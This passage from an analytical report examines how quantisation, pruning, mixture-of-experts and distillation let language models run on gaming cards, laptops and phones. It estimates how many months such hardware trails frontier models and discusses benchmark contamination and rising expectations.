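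Developers accept this because the resulting models take less computation to run. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so a developer who uses 20 times as much data per parameter, with the same total training computation, gets a network about 4.5 times smaller (√20), trained on 4.5 times as much text. The network is somewhat less able than the best one that could be trained with that computation, but it needs 4.5 times less memory traffic and arithmetic per token.

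The table gives approximate savings for a language model.

| Method | Space in memory | Bytes read per token | FLOPs per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation from 16 bits to 4 | ÷ 4 | ÷ 4 | same |
| Pruning half the weights of a 4-bit model, scattered | ÷ 1.3 | ÷ 1.3 | up to ÷ 2 |
| Skipping zeros in the arithmetic only | same | same | up to ÷ 2 |
| Removing half the layers | ÷ 2 | ÷ 2 | ÷ 2 |
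| Mixture of experts, 3 of 30 billion parameters in use | same | ÷ 10 | ÷ 10 |
| A better-trained 3-billion model in place of an 8-billion one | ÷ 2.7 | ÷ 2.7 | ÷ 2.7 |

### How far smaller hardware trails the frontier

In August 2025, Epoch AI measured progress at a fixed ability in months instead of FLOPs. It found that the best models that fit on one gaming graphics card, such as NVIDIA's RTX 5090, reached a given score 6 to 12 months after a frontier model first did, depending on the test. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 47% on GPQA in February 2024, and Qwen2.5 32B matched it less than seven months later.

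Epoch AI's list of its work on open models up to October 2026 has no newer figure for a single card, but its index allows a rough estimate. Epoch AI gives 144.9 points to Alibaba's hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from February 2026. At 4 bits, the model would take up 17.5 gigabytes and fit on an RTX 5090. OpenAI's o3 passed that score in April 2025, so the lag is about ten months. Given the uncertainty in the model's score, the lag could be anywhere from about 3 to 14 months.

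Without a size limit, open models are closer to the frontier. They have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, up slightly from three months in October 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found a lag of 3.4 months in June using a different index. In October, Epoch AI estimated the lag in hacking ability at 6 to 7 months. These lags don't apply to models people can run at home, because the best open models, such as Kimi K2.6, are far too large.

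### One score, from the data centre to the phone

The scores that Epoch AI collected show how quickly a fixed task can move to smaller hardware. In September 2024, a GPQA score of 60% required a model in a data centre. MMLU-Pro, in the last column, tests knowledge and reasoning across a broader range of subjects.

| Released | Model | Size at 4 bits | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI o1-mini | not public | 60% | 74% |
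| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1, distilled to 33 billion parameters | 16.5 GB | 62% | 74% |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek R1, distilled to 8.2 billion parameters | 4.1 GB | 61% | 74% |
| August 2025 | Tencent Hunyuan 4B | 2.1 GB | 61% | 52% |

The 33-billion-parameter model suits a gaming card such as the RTX 5090. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) gives that card's memory bandwidth as up to 1.8 terabytes per second, which allows about 110 tokens per second. The 8-billion model fits on an ordinary laptop, and at the 76.8 gigabytes per second of the computer in the memory section, it can generate at most about 19 tokens per second. The 4-billion model fits on a phone with enough free memory, and at 60 gigabytes per second it can generate at most about 29. In under eleven months, the model needed to reach this score went from one that ran in a data centre to one small enough for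 a phone.

The phone reads 31 times fewer bytes per token than the 33-billion-parameter model requires at 16 bits. Quantisation accounts for a factor of 4 and the smaller network for a factor of about 8.

The score also doesn't reflect how long an answer takes. All of the small models write long chains of reasoning. If a question takes 5,000 tokens, the gaming card needs at least 46 seconds, the phone nearly three minutes, and the laptop, with the larger model, four and a half minutes. The phone would also heat up and slow down. Developers normally report scores at 16 bits, so the 4-bit versions may score slightly lower.

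The 4-billion-parameter Tencent model also kept only part of the ability, matching o1-mini on GPQA but scoring 22 points lower on MMLU-Pro. Qwen2.5 32B, which does not write long reasoning, scored 14 points lower than the Tencent model on GPQA but 18 points higher on MMLU-Pro. This fits Li's finding that reasoning skill compresses into fewer parameters much better than knowledge does.

In a second, slower example, Tunguz (2026) found in *Pocket Power* that Google's phone-sized Gemma 4 E4B matched GPT-4o on a test of short programming problems 23 months after GPT-4o's release. Tunguz is an investor and used a single test, but the result is a reason not to treat eleven months as typical.

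### Tuning to benchmarks

Small open models may look better on tests than in use, because their developers know which tests people will check and training data collected from the web can contain the test questions. Epoch AI says this is one reason the real lag of gaming hardware may be somewhat longer than 6 to 12 months.

*How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis, measured the effect by comparing nine tests with public questions and eight with private ones. It set thresholds on each test, usually every five percentage points, and counted the months between the first closed model to cross each threshold and the first open one. Open models trailed by 4 to 6 months on the public tests and by 8 to 10 months on the private ones.

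The true effect of tuning could be smaller than this difference. Some closed developers had access to questions on the supposedly private tests, which would make the lag on those tests look longer. Testers also often ran the open models through outside companies, whose software can make a model slightly worse. But developers may train on the kinds of tasks in a test without seeing its questions, so the lag on everyday work could be longer than the lag on private tests.

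### A moving frontier and rising expectations

The RTX 5090, a gaming card, has about 30 times the memory bandwidth of the Xiaomi 15. It also has 32 gigabytes of memory, while phones often have less than 4 gigabytes free for a model. The lag is therefore longer on a phone than the 6 to 12 months on a gaming card.

Frontier models also keep improving. According to Epoch AI, they gained 14 points a year on the Capabilities Index after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning gained 6. At 14 points a year, a ten-month lag equals about 12 points, more than the gap of about 8 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the lag stays constant, owners of smaller hardware would remain the same number of points behind.

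A simple calculation shows whether the lag should grow. Suppose the computation for a fixed ability falls by a factor of g each year, the computation per token in data-centre models grows by a factor of f, and those models now use R times as much per token as a phone can manage. The phone then matches the data-centre models of T years ago, where

T = ln R ÷ ln(g × f)

Llama 3.1-405B uses 135 times as many parameters per token as a 3-billion-parameter phone model. With g = 3 and f = 1.2, the growth rate for large open models, the lag is 3.8 years. If g is instead 11, as in the Densing Law, the lag falls to 1.9 years.

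If phone memory bandwidth grows 10% a year, R rises about 9% a year and the lag grows by less than a month each year. If computation per token grew 5-fold a year, as the computation used for frontier training has, the lag would grow by almost seven months a year. How fast phones fall behind therefore depends mostly on whether the models people use in data centres keep growing. The known sizes of open models suggest that data-centre models have grown slowly.

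Rising expectations can cancel the savings even when the technology keeps pace. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of any given test score fell sharply over the period they studied, but the total cost of running a test stayed flat or rose. Developers and their customers used the savings for larger models and longer reasoning. World token use has grown about tenfold a year, which fits this pattern.

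Expectations can also rise further. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including the two at the top of its index, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. People who want that kind of help have little reason to settle for last year's ability. But once a small model does dictation or notification summaries well, a better one adds little.

### Developers choose the size to fit the hardware

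Developers usually choose an on-device model's size to fit the phone it will run on. On a phone with a memory bandwidth of 60 gigabytes per second, a model that must generate 35 tokens per second can have at most 1.7 gigabytes of weights, or 3.4 billion parameters at 4 bits. Apple's main on-device model has stayed at about 3 billion parameters since 2024. Apple has not explained why, and free memory may have mattered as much as speed, but both limits lead to a similar size.

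Because developers work this way, the shortfall on a device usually appears as lower ability instead of slowness. A phone's tokens per second can stay acceptable for years while its model remains much worse than the one in the data centre. Examples include the iPhone in Saad-Falcon and colleagues' tests and Tesla's older cars, which received a smaller driving network. On microcontrollers, a developer can choose almost any balance of speed and accuracy, as with the two versions of MCUNet.

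Reasoning models make responses slow again, because a model of fixed size can perform better by writing more tokens before it answers. On a phone, that means waiting minutes and using more battery.
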